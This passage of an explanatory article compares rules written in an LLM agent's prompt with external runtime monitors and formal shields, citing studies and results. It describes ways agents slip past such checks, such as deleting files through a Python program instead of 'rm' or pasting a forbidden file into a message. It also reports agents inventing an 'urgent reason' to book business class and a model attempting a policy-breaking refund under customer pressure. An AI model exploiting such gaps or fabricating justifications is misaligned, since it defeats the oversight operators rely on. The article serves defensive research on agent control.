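At the strictest setting, at least 87 percent of runs ended with neither an accident nor a finished task. Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, but the agent could ignore them. The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds per decision once it had stored the estimated probabilities. Formally bounding the error of these estimates would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs, so even the "stop" setting relies on probabilities without such a bound.

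### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The simplest way to give a language model a rule is to write it in the prompt. Like a penalty in reinforcement learning, this makes violations less likely but still possible. A check outside the model applies regardless of what the model writes, provided every tool call passes through it.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared the two by having GPT-4 control a simulated household robot under one to five rules. The "safety chip" in the table is their enforcement program, which tracks an automaton built from LTL formulas.

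| How the agent received the rules | Safe runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% | 94% |
| In the prompt | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, formulas translated by a language model | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, same method with formulas checked by experts | 100% | 98% |

In tests on a real robot with more than five rules to follow, the agent given the rules in its prompt never completed a run safely, while the agent with the safety chip always did.

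Models have become much better at following instructions since then, but the late-2025 results above show that they still sometimes fail to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund policy in its prompt but still tried to send a refund to a different account when a simulated customer insisted. In 17 retail tests with such customers, it completed the harmful request 29 percent of the time without enforcement and never with it.

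A check outside the model isn't a hard limit if it relies on a second language model, which can also misread the rules. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, compliance on ordinary retail tasks rose from 38 to only 77 percent, and completed tasks fell from 26 to 10 percent.

### Where the guarantees stop

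A shield looks ahead using a finite model of the environment, and nobody has such a model of the internet or a company's email. A rule that restricts sending files doesn't require look-ahead, because the agent can always comply by not sending the file. Look-ahead is necessary when an action creates a duty that the agent may later be unable to fulfil.

Suppose an agent that opens a customer record must close it again, and may close it only after a manager approves the changes. The solver of Kamath and colleagues permits opening the record because at least one possible future satisfies both rules, one in which the manager approves. If the manager refuses, the agent is stuck with an open record. Their guarantee for whole sessions covers only sessions that end with every duty fulfilled. Anand and colleagues, by contrast, compute a game between the agent and its tools, but its states include only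 what the rules mention, so the game can't be used to predict any other effect of a call.

A single permitted tool can also have many different effects. In a grid world, "north" moves the agent one cell, whereas "run this Python program" can do almost anything a computer can. One AgentSpec condition checks for destructive commands such as "rm", which deletes files, but a program can delete files in many other ways. An agent forbidden to send a file could also paste its contents into an ordinary message. The automaton would record no violation because the agent never called "send" on the file.

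To catch this, a rule has to refer to the meaning of the text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) classes such rules as ones that a monitor of tool calls cannot check. Anand and colleagues use a language model to translate free text into events that their formal rules can handle, but the shield is then only as reliable as that translation. In their travel-booking example, agents often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class, which a rule that only required the agent to state a reason would have allowed.

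Language models often draft the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87 percent of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, protecting only the system files named in the examples or limiting speed only in the fast lane. Another was too broad and banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Kamath and colleagues had better results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rules led to the same compliance and completion rates as handwritten ones, though the researchers tested its rules with only one agent on the ordinary retail tasks.

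Anand and colleagues have one model translate a company manual into rules while another writes test cases, and they revise the rules until they agree with the test cases. They note that the rules may still be wrong, since both models may misread the manual in the same way. *Tether* (2026) offers a stronger check. The user states a property that the rules should guarantee, such as that secret data never reaches the agent, and a language model tries to prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean checks every step, so the user doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. But the user still has to think of the property, and a proof about secret data doesn't show that the rules handle refunds correctly.
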